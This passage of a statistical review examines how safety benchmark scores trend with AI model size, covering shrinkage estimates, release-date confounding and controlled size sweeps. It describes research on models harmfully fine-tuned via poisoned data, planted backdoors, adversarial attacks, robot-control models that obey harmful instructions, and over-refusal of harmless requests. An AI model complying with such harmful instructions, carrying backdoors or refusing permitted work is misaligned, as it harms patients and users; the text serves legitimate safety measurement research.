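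Some of the instability seems to come from the way benchmarks are scored. Hardy and colleagues also used the answers to individual questions to estimate a general ability that all six benchmarks share. The slope of this general ability reached 0.97 on an index where 1 means perfectly stable. The slope of the ordinary scores reached 0.53 on a similar index, though they caution that the two indices are not directly interchangeable.

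A safety study with four or eight developers has far less information about τ. A simple estimate subtracts the average squared standard error, which is the part due to noise, from the variance of the fitted slopes. Suppose the true τ is 3 and each slope has a standard error of 3. The result is zero or negative 32% of the time with four developers and 16% of the time with eight, and software then reports that the slopes do not vary. Even if every slope were known exactly, the 95% interval for τ would be 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate with four developers and 0.7 to 2.0 times with eight.

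### Shrinkage

An estimate of the average slope and of τ can improve the estimate for each individual developer. A steep slope from a small family may reflect a developer that really is unusual, or ordinary noise. Shrinkage weighs these two possibilities by pulling each slope toward the average:

shrunken slope = β + w × (fitted slope − β)

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the fitted slope. The weight w is close to 1 for a precise slope and close to 0 for a noisy one.

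Suppose the average slope is 2 points per decade, τ is 3, and a developer's fitted slope is 10 with a standard error of 8. The weight is 9/(9 + 64), or 0.12, so the shrunken slope is 2 + 0.12 × (10 − 2), which is about 3. The other rows use a smaller standard error or a negative slope.

| Fitted slope | Standard error | Weight | Shrunken slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.69 | 7.5 |
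| −6 | 8 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| −6 | 2 | 0.69 | −3.5 |

In the third row, the line fitted to the developer's own data falls, but the best estimate rises gently. In the first row, the uncertainty left after shrinking is 2.8 points, barely less than the 3-point spread among developers, so almost everything known about that slope comes from the other developers.

Shrinkage also counteracts the exaggeration that comes from picking out the most striking slope, because it pulls extreme, noisy estimates a long way toward the average. This works only if β, τ and the standard errors are about right. The developers must also be comparable, meaning that before seeing the scores nobody had reason to expect one developer's slope to be higher than another's. If one company trains its small models by a different method, shrinking its slope toward the other companies' average will hide a real difference.

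### The Gemma 2 exception

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used shrinkage on a model series that seemed to go against the general trend. They tested whether larger models pick up bad behaviour more readily when a small share of their fine-tuning data is harmful. They note that an earlier study ran two experiments on three sizes of model from one series. The larger models were more susceptible in one experiment, but the largest was less susceptible in the other.

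Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: Google's Gemma 1 and 2; Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and 2; and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. There were three kinds of harmful material: harmful answers, politically biased commentary and insecure code. After each of five passes through the data, a score measured how much more of the unwanted behaviour the model showed than before fine-tuning. A line that rises with model size means that larger models are more susceptible.

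Their main regression has a constant for each series, a constant for each harmful share and one common slope on log size. After five passes, the common slope was positive for all three kinds of material.

| Harmful material | Common slope | Standard error | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Biased commentary | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

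The scores for harmful answers run from 0 to 1, and the other scores run from −1 to 1. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the first slope is 0.145 per tenfold increase in size.

The p-values match a normal distribution, which suits a large number of clusters. Bowen and colleagues call the clusters models in the text but model series in the table's caption. If the clusters are the eight series, a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom would be more appropriate. The p-value for biased commentary would then rise to just above 0.05, and the one for harmful answers would stay below 0.02. The eight series also come from only four developers, so they may not be fully independent. The evidence for a positive average slope is good for harmful answers and weaker for the other two.

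Gemma 2 appeared to show the opposite trend, with larger models less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this and singled out the series because its slope was the lowest. If eight series had the same true slope and equally precise estimates, the lowest estimate would on average fall 1.4 standard errors below the true slope. Gemma 2's raw slope would therefore exaggerate how unusual the series is.

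They corrected for this in two ways. First, they fitted a separate slope for each series, estimated the mean and spread of the true slopes from all eight, and shrank Gemma 2's slope accordingly. This also gives a probability that its true slope is negative. The second method, a hybrid estimator, uses the behavior of the lowest of several estimates to adjust both the estimate and its interval for having been selected. It does not assume that the true slopes share a distribution. The results after five passes were as follows.

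| Harmful material | Shrunken slope for Gemma 2 | Probability that the slope is negative | Hybrid estimate | 95% hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | −0.063 | 96% | −0.122 | −0.207 to −0.035 |
| Biased commentary | −0.141 | Over 99.9% | −0.141 | −0.224 to −0.058 |
| Insecure code | −0.011 | 64% | −0.028 | −0.106 to 0.050 |

Bowen and colleagues conclude that Gemma 2 probably becomes less susceptible with size. The evidence is strongest for biased commentary, where both methods give clearly negative slopes after every pass. For insecure code, the probability of such a decrease is only 64%, and it was 36% after two passes.

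The two methods sometimes give different results. After one pass on harmful answers, shrinkage gave a probability above 99.9% that the slope was negative, but the hybrid method estimated the slope at −0.004, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.060.

Both corrections also rely on the standard error of Gemma 2's slope, which is probably too small. Google released Gemma 2 in only three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, so at most three models determine its slope. Testing each model with several harmful shares doesn't add models. Bowen and colleagues clustered the errors by model in this regression. For a line through three evenly spaced sizes, the basic clustered formula gives on average only a sixth of the slope's true variance, because the line passes close to the points. This makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.4.

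If that happened here, the slope for biased commentary would be about 1.4 standard errors below zero instead of 3.3. A larger standard error would also have pulled the estimate further toward the positive slopes of the other series. The results still favour a negative slope for Gemma 2, but a probability above 99.9% is much too high for a line fitted to three models.

Bowen and colleagues also repeated the main regression without Gemma 2. With all eight series, the common slope was significant at the 5% level in seven of the 15 combinations of material and number of passes. Without Gemma 2, it was significant in 14 and narrowly missed significance in the other. So one of the eight series greatly affects the strength of the average trend.

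The refit is informative if Gemma 2's behaviour comes from something other developers are unlikely to copy, which is the reason Bowen and colleagues give for considering it. But removing the lowest slope will raise the average and reduce the spread in any set of series, even when all the differences are noise, and the new p-values do not account for this. Gemma 2 is also evidence that some series can go the other way, so leaving it out would make a forecast about an unknown developer too confident.

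Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation from a larger model may explain the exception. They add that the small Gemma 2 models may be unusually susceptible, rather than the large ones unusually robust. The 2B model was more susceptible than other models of similar size. With three evenly spaced sizes, the middle model does not affect the slope, so an unusual 2B model could produce the whole trend.

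If Google distilled only the smaller Gemma 2 models, the training method changes with size within the series, so a constant for the series cannot remove its effect. Shrinkage would not solve the problem either, because Gemma 2 would not be comparable with series whose models were all trained the same way. A direct test would compare distilled and undistilled models of the same size, fine-tuned on the same data.

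## Release dates and developer choices that move with size

Pooling models from several developers makes the estimated slope more precise, but it cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of other things that change with size within the families. Distillation may be one such confounder in Gemma 2. Release date is the easiest confounder of this kind to measure.

### How release dates tilt the line

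Suppose that a model's score depends on both its size and its release date:

score = a + b × x + c × t + error

where x is the log size and t is the release date in years. The effect of size at a fixed date is b, and c is the yearly improvement at a fixed size. Suppose also that release dates drift with size:

t = g + d × x + remainder

where d is how many years later models come out, on average, for each decade of size. Substituting the second equation into the first shows what happens when a researcher leaves date out:

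fitted slope = b + c × d

The extra term c × d is called omitted-variable bias. For least-squares estimates, the identity holds exactly in any set of models when d is the slope of a line fitted to the release dates.

Suppose size has no effect on safety (b = 0), but safety improves by 10 points a year and each tenfold increase in size arrives 1.2 years later. A 1B model answers 50% of prompts safely, a 10B model released 1.2 years later answers 62%, and a 100B model released 1.2 years after that answers 74%. The fitted line rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in size, with an R squared of 1. More prompts would not reveal the problem, and neither would more models released on the same schedule.

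The bias can also run the other way, because d is negative if a developer shrinks its large models into small ones and releases the small ones later. With d = −0.5 and the same yearly improvement, larger models would look 5 points less safe for each tenfold increase in size. Release date doesn't help explain the pediatric study's "scale paradox", in which Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B model was released later, so a general improvement over time would have favoured it.

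When a developer releases all the models in a family on one day, d is zero and release date causes no bias. Bias appears when a researcher fits one line to several generations of models. Release date is a proxy for cleaner training data, newer safety methods, and sometimes benchmark prompts that have leaked into the training data.

### Adding date to a regression on four models

The obvious remedy is to put date into the regression. Least squares then estimates the size effect from only the part of size that date does not predict. If size and date have a correlation of r, a share 1 − r² of the spread in log size remains, so

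standard error of b = s / √( Sxx × (1 − r²) )

When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance in each remains after accounting for the other, and the standard error of each estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/√0.19, or about 2.3. This overlap is called collinearity.

With four models, fitting a third quantity also leaves the regression with only one degree of freedom, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 4.30 to 12.71. The table uses the four Gemma 3 sizes with hypothetical release dates (Google released the real models together).

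| Correlation of size and date | Standard error multiplied by | 95% half-width per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Date left out | 1.0 | 4.0 s |
| 0 | 1.0 | 12 s |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 14 s |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 27 s |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 84 s |

If s is 2 points, a correlation of 0.9 gives an interval of ±54 points per decade. Leaving release date out of the fit makes the interval much narrower but centres it on b + c × d instead of b.

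It can be better to estimate the date effect from a larger set of models. Suppose that scores in such a set improve by 10 points a year, with a standard error of 3. In the example above, the corrected slope is 12 − 1.2 × 10 = 0, and the estimated date effect adds a standard error of 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 points. This assumes that the developer improves at the same pace as the larger set.

### Size and date in the care-robot study

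*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* is the study that best separates model size from release date. Each of its 72 models controlled a simulated robot in a patient room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an alarm or give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The average violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

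Newer models had lower violation rates, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across all 72 models and −0.46 among the 46 open-weight ones. Larger open-weight models also had lower rates, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The regression included both size and release date for 45 open-weight models from four families. Each coefficient is the change in violation rate when size or date increases by one standard deviation.

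| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log size | −0.105 | −0.154 to −0.055 |
| Release date | −0.130 | −0.176 to −0.085 |

A model one standard deviation larger than another of the same date would have a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower. The effects of size and date are both clear, and collinearity is not much of a problem. The standard errors imply a correlation between size and date of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, which inflates those errors by no more than about 15%. The two effects can be separated because the data include several generations of models at similar sizes, which a single family could not provide.

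Each coefficient depends on how widely the tested models spread in size or date, so the similar coefficients don't show that size and date matter equally in general. The paper does not give the standard deviation of log10 size. If it were 0.6, the size effect would be 17.5 points per tenfold increase in size, and if it were 0.8, the effect would be 13 points.

The regression also had a random intercept for each family, and the estimated variance of these intercepts was zero. Llama models averaged 80.7% and Qwen models 63.4%, but a variance of zero, taken literally, means that families do not differ once size and date are accounted for. The paper suggests that size and recency largely explain the differences between families, though it calls this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive" because there are only four families.

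That caution is justified. If the true standard deviation between families were 4 or 5 points after the adjustment, the estimate from four equally large families would still be zero about 30% of the time. Release date also overlaps with developer, because the Llama models stop at version 3.2, from 2024, while the Qwen and Gemma models continue into later generations. The date coefficient may therefore include some of the difference between Meta and the other developers.

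With a family variance of zero, the regression effectively fits one line to all the models, with release date as an added predictor. Its intervals treat the 45 models as independent. But the open-weight set apparently includes 14 medical models that developers fine-tuned from general models, mostly ones in the same set. Each medical model has the same size as the general model it came from and shares most of its training.

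The regression has no family-specific slopes either. The paper notes that Llama models kept high violation rates even at 70B, and that improvement over time was weaker or uneven in Qwen and Gemini. One common slope for size and one for date cannot show these differences, so −0.105 is not an estimate for any particular developer.

### Training that differs by size

Adjusting for release date does not control for developer choices that vary between model sizes within a single release. Some developers document these choices. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage post-training process for the 32B and 235B models, while the dense models from 0.6B to 14B and the 30B mixture-of-experts model were post-trained mainly by distillation from those two.

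This difference in training could also explain the Qwen3 scores in *SafeRBench*, if they come from the original releases. Safety rose with size up to 14B among distilled models, then fell for the 32B and 235B models, which took the longer training route. The 30B model, which scored best, was also distilled. Only two models took the longer route, so the scores cannot show whether training, size or something else caused the drop.

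The DeepSeek-R1 series is even less uniform. According to DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 671B model was trained to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The smaller models, from 1.5B to 70B, are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the large model's output. A size trend fitted to the series therefore mixes base models from three developers.

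Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 (2024) by pruning the 8B Llama 3.1 model, which means removing parts of the trained network to make it smaller. Meta then distilled from larger Llama models to recover the lost performance. A trend line from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B therefore compares a pruned model with one that Meta trained at full size.

The amount of safety training can also depend on size unintentionally. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, gave extra safety training to a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They built each model's training set from requests that the model had answered unsafely, so a model that started out safer had a smaller training set. The sets ranged from 2,153 to 6,410 unsafe answers. The large models also needed more hardware and trained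 with a higher learning rate and larger batches.

The larger models were safer before this extra training, but a model's response to it depended more on its family than on its size. After 1,000 examples, the 8B Llama model was safer than the 72B Qwen model, so a modest difference in safety training can outweigh a ninefold difference in size.

Later fine-tuning can also change a slope. In the care-robot study, the medical version of Gemma had a higher violation rate than the general version at 4B but a lower one at 27B, so medical fine-tuning made the larger model's advantage look greater.

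### Refusal policy, reasoning and filters

Developers choose how readily a model refuses doubtful requests, and may choose differently for a small model meant for phones than for a large one meant for public chat. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show how strongly this choice affects benchmark scores. They ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and looked for underlying traits that explain which models do well on which tests. One trait, which they call refusal strictness, raises scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, and lowers them on a test of harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores each correlate at about −0.7 with scores on the harmless-request test.

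If a developer makes its larger models stricter, they will look safer on HarmBench and less useful on a test of harmless requests. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, so its trend with size could stay flat. Reporting the refusal rate on harmless requests alongside the violation rate helps to identify a change in policy.

Violations and over-refusal can trade off among one developer's models even when they barely do so overall. To measure over-refusal, the care-robot study rewrote all 270 instructions into harmless ones and counted refusals. The correlation between violation and over-refusal rates was only −0.10 across 72 models, but −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models.

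Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can change a model's score without changing its parameter count. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with and without reasoning on planning tasks for robots. Turning reasoning on raised the share of tasks with a working plan by 47.8 percentage points and the share with a plan that was also safe by 37.4. It lowered both shares for two Qwen3 models. A researcher who uses each model's default setting may therefore confuse the effect of reasoning with the effect of size.

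A developer can filter the requests and answers of a model it serves online, so a test of that service measures the model and the filter together, whereas a test of downloaded weights measures only the model. If a family's largest model is available only as a filtered service, the slope of the fitted size trend includes the filter's effect.

Even the same instruction can affect models differently. The care-robot study changed the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80% to include a reminder to behave responsibly. Their average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. But the 4B medical Gemma model went from refusing 7.0% of the harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%.

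### Which sizes reach the public

Outsiders can test only the models a developer releases, and the decision to release may depend on both size and safety. Suppose that repeated training runs give an average violation rate of 20% at every size, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. The developer releases its 10B model whatever the rate, but retrains the 100B model until the rate is below 15%. The released 100B model then has an average rate of 12.4%, so the fitted line falls by 7.6 points from 10B to 100B even though size has no effect.

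This line accurately describes the released models and is useful to someone choosing between them, but it does not show how a tenfold increase in size affects a training run. No regression on the released models can recover the runs the developer discarded. The only remedy is for the developer to report those runs, or at least the rule it used to decide which models to release.

Release decisions can also hide part of a real size trend. If a developer applies the same limit to models of every size and releases only those that pass, the worst scores will be missing from the data, mostly at the sizes where they are most likely.

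### Planning ability and safety

Capability is harder to classify than release date or training method. Larger models are usually more capable, and capability can make a model safer or more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues measure the two separately.

The DESPITE benchmark has 12,279 tasks, written in a formal language that lists the available actions and their effects. In one task, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Placing it on the table or in a closed drawer achieves the goal, but only the drawer is safe. The description mentions the child but doesn't state that the table is dangerous. A program executes the model's plan and checks for harm, so the scores don't include errors from a judge model.

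Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 difficult tasks and calculated three rates. Feasibility (F) is the share of plans that reach the goal. Safety (S) is the share that reach the goal without triggering a danger. Safety intention (SI) is the share that trigger no danger when the program forces every action to work, so a careful plan can still count if it contains a planning mistake. They then fitted a line to each rate against total parameters, using 18 open models from 3B to 671B.

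Three of the 18 points are reasoning variants of models whose non-reasoning versions are also in the set. The last two columns are refits to the published scores.

| Rate | Published slope (points per decade) | Without the three reasoning variants | Without DeepSeek's reasoning variant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 26.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| Safety | 12.0 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| Safety intention | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

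The order of the slopes is stable, but the choice of one setting for one model accounts for a third of the safety slope. Safety intention also rises slightly with size. The usual formula gives its published slope a 95% interval of 1.8 to 7.3 points per tenfold increase in model size.

These lines ignore release dates, and the larger models tend to be newer. By their public release dates, models are about 0.46 years newer for each tenfold increase in size (d), and the correlation between date and log size is about 0.6. Adding date to the fit lowers the feasibility slope from 26.8 to 24.5 points per tenfold increase and gives an improvement of about 5 points a year. This matches the omitted-variable formula, since 24.5 + 5 × 0.46 is 26.8. Date therefore seems to explain little of this trend, although the yearly improvement has a standard error of 9 points.

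Zhang and colleagues explain the gap between the slopes with a product:

S ≈ F × SI

The fit across all 23 models has an R squared of 0.99. The paper concludes that larger open models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work, and that they are little better than smaller ones at avoiding danger.

The product would be exact if, for each model, planning success and danger avoidance were unrelated from task to task. The high R squared is weak evidence of that, and models with intermediate F are a better test, because the product must be nearly accurate when F is very low or very high. When F is near zero, S must be near zero too, and when F is near 100%, nearly every plan works, so S and SI are almost equal.

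| Model | F (%) | SI (%) | F × SI (%) | S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5 | 52.0 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.7 | 55.7 | 12.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, reasoning | 22.5 | 49.8 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 15.9 | 56.3 | 9.0 | 3.3 |

The product is too high for all 18 open models, and more than three times too high for one. Working plans are therefore dangerous more often than failed ones. One possible reason is that the safe plan typically needs an extra action, which gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Another is that a badly broken plan may avoid danger by accident and still earn credit for safety intention. Zhang and colleagues inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic label every time, so frequent errors of that kind are unlikely, though a rate of up to about 6% is still possible.

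The safety score (S) is exactly the planning score (F) multiplied by the share of working plans that are safe, so a gain in S can't be divided neatly between the two factors. From Llama 3.1 8B to 405B, F rises from 3.9% to 52.5% and the safe share of working plans rises from 29.3% to 41.2%, so S rises from 1.1% to 21.6%. Planning accounts for about 70% of the gain if its improvement is counted first, and about 98% if the improvement in the safe share is counted first. Planning appears to matter more in both calculations, but its exact share depends on the order.

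The decomposition does not identify causes either. The same training may improve both factors, and a model may need a certain level of planning ability before it can anticipate harm. Three commercial reasoning models scored 71% to 81% on safety intention, far above the open models. Zhang and colleagues argue that training methods explain this gap better than size does. That is plausible, but the developers have not published the sizes of these models.

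Scores from the same plans can support opposite claims about size. The share of tasks with a working but dangerous plan is F − S, so it rises by 26.8 − 12.0 = 14.8 points per tenfold increase in model size. A user who wants the robot to finish more tasks safely will prefer the larger model, but someone who wants it to carry out fewer harmful plans may prefer the smaller one because most of its plans fail.

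### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how safety and capability overlap across many benchmarks. The title refers to passing off ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They combined standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capability score, weighting each test by how strongly it correlated with the others. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and scores on each safety benchmark, separately for 24 base models and 22 chat models. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to be safer on that test.

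| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.80 |
| SafetyBench | Questions about safety | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.08 |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for weapons | −0.86 |

For base models, the HarmBench correlation was −0.51, so more capable models tended to be less safe, and training for chat had removed this tendency. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety research focus on measures that do not simply improve with scale. They also warned that the correlations depend on the chosen models and benchmarks.

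Their capability score had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute. If capability correlates as strongly with log model size, adding it to a size regression multiplies the standard error of the size slope by 3.6, because there are too few small but capable models, and large but weak ones, to separate the two effects.

Later studies have found a less consistent pattern. In an analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a single underlying trait explained only 47% of the differences between models, and three traits explained 77%. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those that share a safety label rank models less similarly than those that share a capability label. It adds that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad. Adjusting "safety" for capability therefore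 means something different for each benchmark.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the relation also depends on how a test is scored. R-Judge tests whether models can identify dangerous behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Across 20 models, its official score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. Across the first nine models tested, this second correlation had been 0.85.

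The correlation between two safety tests was also unstable. Across seven models, the share of harmless records cleared on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, and leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39. A capability adjustment based on a handful of models would be just as unstable.

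Size, release date and capability also explain much of the same variation in safety scores. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, an undated page from a company that tests AI systems, plots safety for more than 50 models. Release date accounts for 27% of the variation, and human preference ratings, a rough measure of capability, account for 30%. Together they would account for 57% if they were unrelated, but only 32% if they had a correlation of 0.8. Giskard also finds that larger models are generally safer, except against attacks that encode a harmful request, which larger models are better at decoding.

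Here, as in the encrypted attacks on Qwen, larger models do more harm partly because they are more capable. This harm is a real effect of size, but a regression that holds decoding ability constant would exclude it from the estimated effect.

### When to adjust

Whether to adjust for something depends on the question, and on whether size causes it.

| Question | Adjust for date? | Adjust for capability? |
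|---|---|---|
| Which of these released models is safer to use? | No | No |
| What would more parameters do under the same training recipe? | Yes | No |
| Are larger models safer than smaller ones of equal ability? | Yes | Yes |

For the second question, release date is usually a confounder, because a model's size does not determine the state of safety research when it comes out. Capability is mostly a consequence of size, so adjusting for capability removes part of size's effect. If size improved safety only by helping models understand requests, the adjusted slope would be zero even though larger models were safer.

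The third question is legitimate, and suits someone who wants to know whether a developer has done more for safety than its models' ability would predict. But its slope is easy to misread. Suppose that data quality q varies between models independently of size, and that

ability = 50 + 10 × x + q

safety = 60 + q

Size has no effect on safety here, and a regression on size alone gives a slope of about zero. Combining the equations gives

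safety = 10 + ability − 10 × x

so a regression that includes ability finds that safety falls by 10 points per decade. Among models of equal ability, the larger ones must have had worse data, and the worse data makes them less safe. Adjusting for capability has created a size trend.

Release date can also be partly a consequence of size. A larger model takes longer to train, and a developer may delay its release for extra safety work because it is large. Adjusting for date then removes the benefit of that work along with the general progress of the field. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of capability benchmarks, regresses each benchmark on release date and analyses what remains. It uses the change in its results to measure how much of the apparent general ability follows release date. The same comparison is useful for a safety trend. If the slope on size barely changes when date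 is added to the regression, it does not depend on how the researcher interprets date. A slope that disappears could mean either that size never mattered or that size affected safety through the delay.

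## Studies that vary size on purpose

A controlled size sweep trains models of several sizes on the same data with the same recipe, and tests them with the same prompts, so that refusal policies and safety budgets can't change along with size. A regression can adjust for such differences only if somebody has recorded them.

### What a sweep holds fixed

The most thorough way to vary size is to train every model from scratch. The Pythia family, which researchers built to study scaling, comes close to this. Its models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Few researchers can afford to do this, so most take released models and add the same training stage to each. Anything the developer did differently at each size before release still affects the comparison.

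Even in Pythia, other things change with size. The larger models have more layers, wider layers or both. They were also trained on less text per parameter, with about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Giving every model the same number of tokens per parameter would remove that difference, but the larger models would then be trained on far more text. A sweep can fix the total amount of text or the amount per parameter, but not both, and the effect of size may differ between the two designs.

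### Robustness in Pythia and Qwen2.5

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Pythia models of different sizes and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B as classifiers, for tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. They then attacked each model by adding a short string of tokens to try to make it change its answer. The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes don't count against its robustness. They trained each classifier with at least three random seeds, but the seeds varied only the fine-tuning, not the original training run.

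On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 results also varied by task, with smaller differences between sizes. Howe and colleagues conclude that larger size alone does not guarantee robustness. Because each task used the same Pythia models and recipe, differences between developers can't explain why the Pythia trends differ across tasks.

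The results were different with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples with the correct answers. Larger models needed fewer of these examples to become robust, but they used more compute in total because each example took more. They were also often more robust to a new form of attack. At every size tested, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, but this advantage for the attacker shrank as models grew.

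### Measuring effort instead of behaviour

Most size trends describe how often models misbehave. Canale instead measures how much work it takes to bring a model's misbehaviour down to a fixed target. He assumes that

effort = a × size^α

where the exponent α describes how quickly the effort grows. If α is 0.5, a model ten times larger needs about three times the effort, and if α is 1, it needs ten times the effort. Canale compares this with a safety budget that grows in proportion to size. An exponent below 1 means that safety takes up a shrinking share of the budget, and an exponent above 1 means a growing share, which he calls alignment debt.

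Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope α, so the half-width formula for a fitted slope applies. Canale's protocol requires at least five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range, all trained with the same data and recipe. It also requires base models, so that a researcher can apply the same safety procedure to all of them from the start.

He preregistered his studies, publishing the design and the decision rule before seeing the results. The rule uses a 95% interval for α, widened to allow for the number of analyses in the study.

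| Position of the whole interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Scaling helps |
| Between 0.9 and 1.1 | Effort keeps pace with size |
| Above 1.1 | Alignment debt |
| Across a boundary | Undetermined |

This rule often gives "undetermined" when the sweep is small. In Canale's first study, the logarithm of the effort scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.59. With that much scatter and one run at each of five sizes over a hundredfold range, even an ordinary 95% interval has a half-width of 0.51, so the rule gives a verdict only if the estimate is below 0.39 or above 1.61. "Keeps pace" is impossible, because the interval is five times as wide as the band it has to fit into. An undetermined result is therefore not evidence that the exponent is close to 1.

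### The cost of robustness in Pythia

For the first study, Canale reanalysed public data from Howe and colleagues. He used eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, a range of 2.5 orders of magnitude, with two seeds each. He measured effort as the compute that adversarial training needed to reduce attack success on the spam task to 10%.

The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78, so a model ten times larger needed about four times the compute for robustness. Its original training took ten times the compute, because every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text. The compute needed for robustness therefore fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. Howe and colleagues describe larger models as less compute-efficient in adversarial training, and Canale classifies the same data as "scaling helps".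 Both descriptions are correct, since the compute needed rises in absolute terms but falls relative to model size.

Leaving out one size at a time gives exponents from 0.55 to 0.66, so no single size produces the result. The verdict is less secure than the estimate, because the widened interval of 0.30 to 0.89 ends just below the boundary of 0.9, and either seed alone would have left the exponent undetermined.

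The training recipe also changed with size. To spend similar amounts of compute on every model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest of the eight models 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest five. The attacks therefore became stronger more gradually for the small models, which probably raised the compute figures for those models and made the exponent too low. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent is 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the changing recipe matters.

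The exponent also depends on the method. When the models had trained against a weaker attack that adds random tokens, none of them ever reached the target, so Canale had no measurement of what reaching it required and could not fit an exponent.

### Four corrections on Qwen2.5

In the second study, Canale trained the models himself, using the same recipe at every size. He used the seven Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B, a range of 2.2 decades. He attached an adapter, a small set of new parameters, to each model and trained only the adapter. He measured effort as the amount of training a model needed to meet the target and still meet it at the next check. A model also had to stay within 2 points of its original score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so that it couldn't succeed by becoming less capable. He ran three seeds at most sizes but only one at 72B.

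The tests for three of the four risks used questions with two possible answers. The truthfulness questions came from TruthfulQA, and the questions on stated dispositions were about whether the model wanted things like power, wealth or its own survival. In the sycophancy test, a user gave an opinion before asking the question. The fourth risk was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Canale planted it in five instruction-tuned models from 0.5B to 14B parameters.

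| Risk | Target rate | Exponent | Widened interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | none | none | Undetermined |

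These exponents describe how compute grows with model size. Compute is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training text, so the exponent would be 1 if every model needed the same number of examples. An exponent of 0.48 means that a model ten times larger needed about 30% as many examples to correct its stated dispositions. It needed about 9% as many to correct false answers.

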